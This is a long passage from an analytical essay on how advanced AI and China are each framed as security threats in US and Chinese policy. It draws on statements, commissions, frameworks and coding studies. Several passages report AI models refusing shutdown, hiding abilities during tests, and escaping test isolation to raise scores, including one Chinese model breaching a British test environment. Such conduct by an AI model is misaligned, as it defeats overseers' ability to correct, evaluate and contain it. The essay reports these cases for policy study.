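Rivalry plays a smaller part in this explanation, so the two theories should predict different outcomes when the great powers are on good terms. Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, when the Cold War was ending and Western fear of the Soviet Union was fading. The climate convention that governments produced in 1992 contained no binding limits on emissions, although drastic action should have become easier to agree on if rivalry were the main obstacle. But the same states had agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases that damage the ozone layer, which is hard to explain if the system of sovereign states prevents such agreements. Sears might answer that the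 collapse of the Soviet Union upset the distribution of power and so favoured national securitization. But if both a tense rivalry and its sudden end can explain failure, his theory needs a measure of stability that a scholar can apply before knowing the result.

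## How have advanced AI and Chinese AI each been presented as the threat?

Since Sears finished his dissertation, Americans debating AI have very often claimed either that AI is the threat or that China is. The table breaks each claim into its parts.

| | AI-as-threat framing | China-as-threat framing |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | AI scientists, safety organizations, some heads of AI companies | Congressional commissions, the White House, AI companies and investors |
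| Threat | AI systems that nobody can control, or that help people kill on a huge scale | A China that equals or overtakes the United States in advanced AI |
| Referent object | Humanity | The United States, sometimes "the free world" |
| Measures sought | Anything from a higher priority for research to a worldwide prohibition | Public money, export controls, military use of AI, fewer rules for American developers |
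| Audience addressed | Governments in general, and the public | Congress and the president, sometimes allied governments |

Many people who worry about AI fit neither framing. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish those who warn of existential risk from accelerationists, who want to unleash the technology, and from critical scholars, who are more concerned with the present. A tenant rejected by a faulty algorithm has a grievance against AI, but the harm threatens nobody's survival, so it fits poorly into either framing.

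### Three statements on behalf of humanity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

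In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization. They point to the word "extinction", the urgency, and the comparison with nuclear war, for which governments have accepted exceptional measures in the past. In their view, the signatories went beyond ordinary risk management.

That seems generous, because the statement describes a threat to survival but gives no deadline or way out, and the signatories requested no particular measure. Governments can also give something priority within ordinary politics. By the three-step test, this was about half of a securitizing move. Leaving out a remedy probably helped, because naming one would have lost the signatures of everyone who preferred another. The signatories sought moral support and left formal support for later.

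Others did propose specific measures that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes his demand that a moratorium on large new training runs be "indefinite and worldwide", an openly extraordinary measure. The same essay describes a reply from the investor Peter Thiel, who warns that fear of existential threats such as AI and climate change could lead to a global tyranny. Thiel is also making a securitizing move, but he presents regulation as the threat.

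The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Participants issued statements at Oxford in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. At Beijing they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and added that technical research and prudent international governance could deal with most of them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call these statements risk-based macrosecuritization because the participants treat humanity as the referent object but want governments to manage AI through regulation, without extraordinary measures.

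This describes the tone of the statements better than some of the requests. The participants at Oxford recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, and wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crosses agreed red lines. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability. Registration alone may be ordinary, since drug companies and aircraft makers accept similar duties, but it is harder to find a precedent for a power to delete a company's product from every computer that holds a copy.

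In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The signatories would lift the ban only after scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

Of the three, this is the clearest request for an extraordinary measure. Several very valuable companies are pursuing superintelligence openly and lawfully, and the signatories want to stop them before the technology exists. A legislature could do this by ordinary statute, much as many countries have banned human reproductive cloning, so the legal form does not determine whether the measure is extraordinary. Floyd's standard is more useful, because people would probably consider such a law permissible only because of the threat. But the signatories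 did not say who should impose the prohibition or how anyone would detect a secret project. The danger would remain if one country acted alone, and a prohibition by all countries would require the great-power agreement that Sears found so rare.

### Developers who warn about their own products

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, which did not require them to give up anything. They did not sign the 2025 statement, which would have committed them to abandoning their companies' main goal.

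Audiences tend to discount speakers who gain from being believed, so when AI executives call their own product dangerous, which seems to go against their interests, the warning ought to carry some weight. But they also keep building the product, so listeners may suspect that the warning helps them in some less obvious way. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* takes this view, arguing that the industry needed a story about AI's drawbacks that it could control. It chose a machine takeover in some future decade, which gives nobody a reason to avoid the product today. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a related complaint, that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from people whom AI is already harming.

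The suspicion fits the executives better than the other signatories. Hinton had left Google shortly before he signed, and Bengio was a university professor, so neither had a product to distract attention from.

Amodei has given a different explanation for building what he fears. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that he also argued that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On this reasoning, a responsible developer has to continue because somebody worse would otherwise get there first. The claim about China thus resolves the apparent contradiction between warning about AI and building it. In an essay of September 2026, however, Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace.

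Altman's requests to senators changed more than his public estimate of the danger did. Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, he suggested to them that a federal agency should license powerful models. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Futerman thinks the early warnings will still constrain the companies. Oil companies resisted the evidence on climate change for decades, whereas AI executives have already said in public that their products might end humanity, so they would find it awkward to argue later that the danger is imaginary. AI companies are functional actors in the 1998 book's sense, like the owner of the polluting factory, but their executives have also made securitizing moves about their own products.

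### The case against China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists their main requests: more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

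Congress could do all this, even the fivefold budget increase, through its usual procedures. The export controls had more serious consequences. In October 2022 the Biden administration used existing powers to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces the policy to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The path from securitizing move to policy can therefore be traced through people as well as arguments.

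In November 2024 another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went much further. It urged Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this recommendation as evidence that a race narrative had taken hold in the United States. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, a kind of power Congress created for war, which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Their choice of the Manhattan Project as a model also invoked a precedent that most Americans regard as a justified emergency. The commission could only make recommendations, and Congress would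 have had to fund the program.

Aschenbrenner had argued for a similar project five months earlier in his essay "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and improve one another so quickly that superintelligence would soon follow. He thought whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. The essay closely follows the grammar of security, with an existential threat, a deadline, and a way out in the form of a government project that keeps the United States ahead and its laboratories safe from spies.

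### Futerman's reading of Aschenbrenner

Futerman counted words in Aschenbrenner's essay to show which of Sears's two narratives it belongs to. "National security" appears 31 times, "existential" seven times and "humanity" six times. Futerman judges that only one use of "existential" unambiguously refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner also wrote that the scenario that worried him most was China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before such systems began to improve themselves rapidly. Futerman takes this to mean that Aschenbrenner fears an adversary stealing AI more than he fears AI itself.

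Counts this small can mislead, since a writer can fear for humanity without using the word "humanity". Aschenbrenner's essay also discusses alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He argues that a lead of one or two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would let the United States spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical moment. If he is right, racing is also the best way to protect humanity, so it matters little which word he uses more often.

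Futerman has several answers to this. The most persuasive is about what officials would do with a lead. To win money and authority for the project, its supporters would have to convince the government that national survival depends on staying ahead. The same government would then have to choose to slow down and let its rival narrow the gap. That would mean desecuritizing the race when it was most frightening. Futerman also points out that security establishments have often believed they were in a race when they were not.

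He also thinks that the essay underestimates the danger of war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and Chinese leaders understood this as well as Aschenbrenner expects, they would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which Futerman wrote with Corin Katzke, argues that such a race would defeat its own purpose, and contrasts a unilateral American project with international control that includes China. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would want a safety regime once it was ahead. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

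Futerman's third objection is that the argument is circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses proposals to pause AI development as "clearly not the way", then uses the resulting race as a reason nobody can pause. This is a real gap in Aschenbrenner's essay, but pointing it out doesn't show that a pause would work. Futerman himself calls the route through humanity securitization harder and by no means guaranteed.

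His broader claim is that the essay could help to create the situation it predicts. A project of that size would cost so much that a government would pay for it only if it already believed that survival was at stake. Without that belief, superintelligence might arrive much later. This applies Wæver's idea of a speech act to a forecast, and the effect depends on how many influential people believe the forecast. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the outcome, though he may be investing in what he sincerely believes. Transformer reports that he founded a hedge fund soon after publishing the essay, and that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres.

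### A threat that calls for fewer rules

The Trump administration also presented China as the rival but drew a different conclusion. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". Abiri also quotes him warning of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. Vance advised European governments not to partner with such regimes. He did not name China in these remarks, but almost everyone in the audience must have understood that he meant it.

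Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying argument that a government should remove rules that slow its developers, because speed contributes more to national security than oversight does. He thinks the argument assumes that a lead in AI would last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the country would be safer after racing ahead without safeguards. He rejects all three assumptions. The first is probably the weakest, because by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

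The White House opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", by declaring that the United States is competing for "global dominance" in AI. It proposed removing federal rules, discouraging state ones, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for the government, especially for the military.

The speech and the plan are hard to classify as securitizing moves. Dominance is a different goal from survival, and most countries get by without it. A Republican administration would also be inclined to cut regulation even if China had no AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) finds that the plan is obviously concerned with security against China, but it also describes how angry national security experts were when the administration let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China. Rendall and colleagues note that the government later allowed sales of the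 more powerful H200 under some conditions. A president who thought that Chinese AI threatened the nation's existence would be unlikely to allow these sales.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that cutting off Chinese companies would only encourage them to make their own chips. He wanted the world, including China, to depend on American technology. This may be sensible, but it is a strategy for winning customers rather than a response to a security threat.

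In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that supporters of the moratorium warned of losing the race to China without it. The moratorium, which did not become law, was the request that came closest to an extraordinary measure, because it would have suspended a normal power of fifty legislatures.

AI companies had encouraged the administration's approach. In its March 2025 comments on the planned Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document, including at least one in every policy proposal, even those on data centres, government purchases and the use of copyrighted material to train AI. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law that would override state laws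 on the most advanced models. Anthropic endorsed the goal of strengthening American dominance and warned that an energy shortage might drive developers abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. It also asked for agencies that could quickly test powerful systems, so companies that adopted the framing did not always ask for less government.

Some companies had used the argument about China years earlier. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

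Anthropic and Nvidia both present China as the rival, but Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, whereas Nvidia calls the controls misguided. Both have a commercial interest in their position, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. The AI Now Institute describes the idea of an arms race with China as a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. These interests make a company's submission weak evidence about China, though they don't show that the threat is false.

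### Counting codes in 25 texts

Quotations can illustrate a framing without showing how common it is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to be more systematic by coding 25 speech acts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press, represented by CNN and the *New York Times*. They began with codes drawn from securitization theory, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and added others after a first reading, ending with 30. They then marked and counted the passages that fitted each code and recorded which codes occurred together.

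Their clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on AI and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission's report | Biden's executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

"Risk" accounted for 42.24 per cent of the codings in the executive order. The commission's report contained 696 references to China, and "adversary" made up 5.5 per cent of its codings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that security bodies tend to discuss AI in terms of threats, while the rest of the executive branch under Biden discussed it in terms of risk. Most of the technical and scientific texts presented humanity as the referent object. Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a conservative programme for government, were exceptions.

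The numbers are small, but the codes that occurred together suggest that speakers who feared a catastrophe and speakers who feared an adversary seldom discussed the same remedies. Across all the texts, "catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once.

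A code measures what a passage is about, which is not always what its author is claiming. A Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security has the highest share for "militarization", at 43.7 per cent. The report explains military uses of AI to members of Congress, and any report on that subject will mention weapons often, even if its author is not alarmed. The commission's mandate was national security and the executive order covered the whole government, so some of the difference between them comes from what each was meant to cover.

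Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for official documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they cannot say how often officials discuss AI without mentioning any danger, although two of their texts contained no security language. They report no check on whether a second coder would have marked the same passages. They wondered whether the contrast reflected a change of president, with threats more prominent under Trump and risks under Biden, but had too few documents to tell. All the texts predate Vance's speech and the Action Plan.

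The study's percentages for the commission's report may describe a different document from the one it cites. It cites the interim report of November 2019, which ran to roughly a hundred pages, and 696 references to China would be a remarkable number for that length. The final report of 2021 was several times longer.

Official texts can also differ from what officials say in private. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation it had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and that they had calculated each move to keep China from winning. The executive order gives little sign of this. A researcher who read only the order would conclude that the administration was managing risk, even though it had also stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips.

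The coding study and Futerman's critique are not fully independent. Both rely on Sears's distinction between the narratives, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thank Futerman for his comments. However, Futerman expects national securitization to crowd out the protection of humanity, whereas Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think its effect depends on which threat a government has in mind and which measures it chooses.

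### Is the race a fiction?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of describing AI development as a race and looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since argued that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and remains one in significant respects.

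Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He says the stronger versions of the story of an AI race with China come almost entirely from the West and do not match how people in China describe or develop AI. He adds that many of those who spread the story stand to gain from it through investments, looser rules or political influence. In his view, the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. His article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first.

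He disputes the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, offers evidence against that claim. China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

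This is good evidence that Beijing had no crash programme that outsiders could see, but weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders want or what they would do if AGI seemed close. Abiri notes that scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules, because the internal debates are closed. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for years while publicly supporting a ban. Large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, but a government could hide the purpose of the work inside them just as easily.

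Those who consider Chinese AI a real concern can also cite public evidence. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, including the head of DeepSeek, whose model alarmed Washington in January 2025. The narrowing gap that undermines Abiri's first assumption also shows that Chinese developers can come close to the best American systems. Chinese AI can matter to other governments even if China is not racing towards superintelligence, because systems well short of that could help its armed forces plan an attack on Taiwan or its intelligence services break into foreign networks.

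There is strong evidence of Chinese capability and ambition in AI, but much less evidence that Chinese leaders are trying to win the race to AGI that Aschenbrenner and the 2024 commission described. The risk of cyberattacks or better missile guidance gives American officials reasons to restrict some exports and improve the country's defences. Justifying a Manhattan Project for AGI would also require evidence that China was pursuing AGI as a route to dominance, or would do so if the United States held back.

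American policy could create that evidence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there told a meeting she was in that the plan's first line had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

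## How do Chinese officials and scholars present the threat from AI?

The Shanghai participant's complaint matters because, by Sears's reasoning, a worldwide limit on AI would probably fail unless China's leaders also feared AI more than they feared their rival.

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Officials and scholars use it for at least three concerns, each with its own remedies.

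| Concern | What is in danger | Where the danger comes from | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Human control and, at worst, human survival | AI systems that act against their instructions | Technical standards, testing, emergency shutdown |
| Social stability | Public order and Communist Party rule | Forbidden content, lost jobs | Content filters, labels, registration of models |
| American containment | China's development and its computer networks | US export controls and US models | Domestic technology, international bodies that include China |

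### The danger of falling behind

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that the central government has been securitizing AI to mobilize people inside the country. The central government, as the securitizing actor, needs effort more than permission from its audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Zeng traces the security language to old anxieties about Chinese technology, the regime's concern for its own security, and tension with other great powers.

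openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* attributes Chinese enthusiasm for AI partly to memories of poverty and of what the Chinese call the Century of Humiliation, which began with the Opium Wars. For people who remember history this way, the danger is having too little AI. In *A Reshaped World*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, scholars at Huaqiao University expected leadership in AI to affect the global distribution of power because it would influence productivity, technical standards and the control of information.

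Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) describes Chinese fears that the country was losing ground to the United States and that ChatGPT threatened its ideology and regime. The government responded by regulating generative AI while trying to advance its own. These aims can conflict, and for some months in 2023 Beijing put control ahead of speed. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots during that time while the internet regulator finished its rules, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a news report from Singapore's CNA.

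Zeng thinks the security language helps to convince people in China but could turn the country inward and seriously harm its AI industry.

The three-step test is hard to apply here. Nyman (2023), in *Towards a global security studies*, argues that China does not fit the European and American experience on which existing security theory rests. A local government that builds a data centre may believe the warning, or it may want the approval of its superiors, and no opposition party can vote against the policy. Extraordinary measures are also difficult to identify. In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a "total concept of national security", and if officials can apply the term "national security" to most areas of policy, it no longer marks a clear break with ordinary politics. Zeng's evidence therefore shows a securitizing move more clearly than a completed securitization.

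### What a word network can show

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) looks for differences between governments by counting which words occur close together in official texts. The collection covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang measured association with normalized pointwise mutual information:

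NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing the word x, and p(x, y) is the share containing both words. The result is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear only together. Guo and Zhang removed most of the weak links and drew a network from the rest. They then ranked each word by degree centrality, the share of the network's other words it is linked to, and by eigenvector centrality, which is high when the words it is linked to are themselves well connected.

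| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan*, by NPMI | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the European Union, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU certifies products, the US manages the reliability of systems sector by sector, and China controls the flow of content to keep society stable. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and think technical adjustments could not bring the three sets of rules into line.

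Some of the counts behind these results are very small. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that appears once falls into 15 windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability", the two words closest to "safety", fell into 15 windows each, so each seems to have appeared only once. That is very little evidence for how a government understands safety. In the Chinese texts, "stability" fell into 135 windows, or about nine appearances. The European result has much more evidence behind it, since "health" fell into 975 windows.

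The method also cannot distinguish between the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang found that *anquan* was the only word linking technical terms such as "model" directly to political ones such as "society", and they infer that Chinese policy merges technical safety with national security. But because the word has both meanings, it could link these terms even if every official kept the meanings separate. The choice of documents also affects the results. The AI Act regulates products, so "conformity assessment" was always likely to rank highly in the European network.

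A link between two words also does not show whether one threatens the other. "AI endangers stability" and "AI strengthens stability" would produce the same link. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from what officials enforce. Their network supports the view that stability is prominent in Chinese discussions of *anquan*, but one has to read the sentences in which the words appear to find out whether officials also fear AI itself.

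### Scholars who fear AI itself

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. In 2020 Fang Binxing, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight human beings. Ya-Qin Zhang, the head of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium.

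Some of these warnings are as stark as any that Western scientists have signed. However, Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they can show that such fears exist in both countries but not how common the fears are. They call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an influential minority.

Other Chinese scholars have since written about the worst case. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Yao and Zhang (2024) discuss possible human extinction, but note that the danger depends on artificial general intelligence, which still faces obstacles. They recommend international cooperation and a balance between development and security. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) uses a "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for what AI might cause. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wants designers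 to set safety thresholds and plan for the worst outcome.

It is unclear how much of this reaches policymakers. In a 2025 commentary, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs judges that many academic debates have had little influence on them. The vocabulary was also unsettled. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system.

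### Official plans for loss of control

Official documents nevertheless include the scholars' fears. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued requirements for generative AI in 2024. Wasil and Durgin quote its instruction that providers be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The requirements also list content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system as a main risk. Providers had to suspend any user who entered forbidden requests three times in a row or five times in a day.

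In September 2024 TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework. CNA reports that its drafters could not rule out AI acquiring resources on its own, replicating, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A second version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports how two scholars explained the change in public commentaries. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology said the new principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory named all three referent objects together, saying the framework protected national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

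Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the second framework was not binding. It proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think it was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the first version had quickly led to new domestic standards. That makes it better evidence of official thinking than a speech to foreign diplomats. But it covered nearly thirty risks, and they note that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules until then. They also observe that AI escaping human control would escape the party's control, which gives Chinese leaders their own reason to fear it.

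The warnings became more concrete in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. The framework states that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Citing industry reports, it describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores. CNA reports that three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 requiring developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for these agents.

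TC260's drafters also call AI innovation the first priority and recommend leaving room for developers to make and correct mistakes. They want officials to act promptly against threats to human survival, but do not propose a general halt or emergency. In Corry's terms, this is a risk-based framing, even though humanity is one of its referent objects.

### American AI as the threat

In the 2026 framework, Beijing also treats export controls as a risk to AI safety, which would look out of place in most Western safety documents. Under supply-chain risks, the framework accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct others' development and cut off chips, software and services. It does not name the United States, but the description fits US chip controls, which Washington sees as a defence against Chinese AI.

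Xi made both kinds of argument at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he said AI must always remain under human control and, in the same observation, urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026).

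Chinese officials also use security arguments. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. His argument closely resembles the China-as-threat framing, with the two countries' roles reversed. It is narrower than Aschenbrenner's, because an attack on power or banking systems would gravely endanger the country but would not give anyone permanent dominance.

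### How far do the two descriptions overlap?

The Chinese and American governments agree most clearly about particular dangers. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged possible misuse of advanced AI and problems in controlling it. Wasil and Durgin quote four American senators who feared that AI would help terrorists develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and China's second framework warns of much the same danger. Brian Tse, whose organization Concordia AI works on safety in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritize them.

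This makes Guo and Zhang's conclusion too strong, at least for AI agents. A system that escapes a test and attacks somebody's servers is the same threat in either country, and it need not be American. CNA reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test environment in August 2026. The two governments could exchange warnings about such escapes without agreeing on censorship or export controls.

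Chinese and American priorities overlap much less. American federal policy has no equivalent to China's rules protecting socialist values, and each government treats the other's advances in AI as a danger to itself. Sears's condition requires both governments to put the shared danger ahead of these concerns. The two countries agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but that does not commit either of them to putting the shared danger first.

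Chinese responses to Amodei's call that month for a slower pace expressed both suspicion of American motives and concern about AI itself. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the support he received from other American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the *Global Times* wrote of a "silent AI Cold War". On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticized "fearmongering". The next day he said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). His two statements are consistent if he accepted the danger but distrusted the Americans warning about it.

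## Can the two framings be combined?

A government can fear AI and a rival at the same time, as Guo's two statements suggest, but acting on both fears is harder. On Sears's account, the framings compete because only one referent object can come first. But a threat to human survival is also a threat to national security, since no nation can outlive humanity, which suggests that the framings could support each other.

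In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman point out that a government could accept all this and still gamble with human survival. In their example, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Officials who care only about national survival would therefore build the superintelligence.

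Someone who cares only about human survival would weigh the same probabilities differently. Suppose a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control.

| | US builds superintelligence | US refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | 10% | 2% |
| China gains dominance | 0% | 18% |
| Total threat to American survival | 10% | 20% |
| Total threat to human survival | 10% | 2% |

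The two people agree on every probability but choose opposite policies. They would agree on restraint if the chance of China going ahead alone fell below 10 per cent, so the framings are easier to combine when a rival's restraint is credible.

### Positive and negative links

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, applies a distinction from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*. A national security claim is linked positively to a global one when governments agree on the threat and on what needs protection, and negatively when they present each other as the threat.

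Suppose the United States decides that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and treats this as a danger to the nation. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly. Other countries would also be safer, since an epidemic can cross borders, and their governments share its interest in keeping such weapons away from private groups. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments could begin with measures like these at home and negotiate later about whatever they cannot solve alone. They would have to negotiate eventually, because American rules do not stop a terrorist from downloading a foreign model.

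Their second example begins with rivalry with China. The United States could require AI companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, so that China cannot copy them. This would also keep the weights from terrorists and might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. The link is negative, but humanity may still benefit.

But the benefit could be smaller than it looks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival will keep pace if it can steal American research, and may consider using force if it can't. Moving all the work to one heavily guarded site would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

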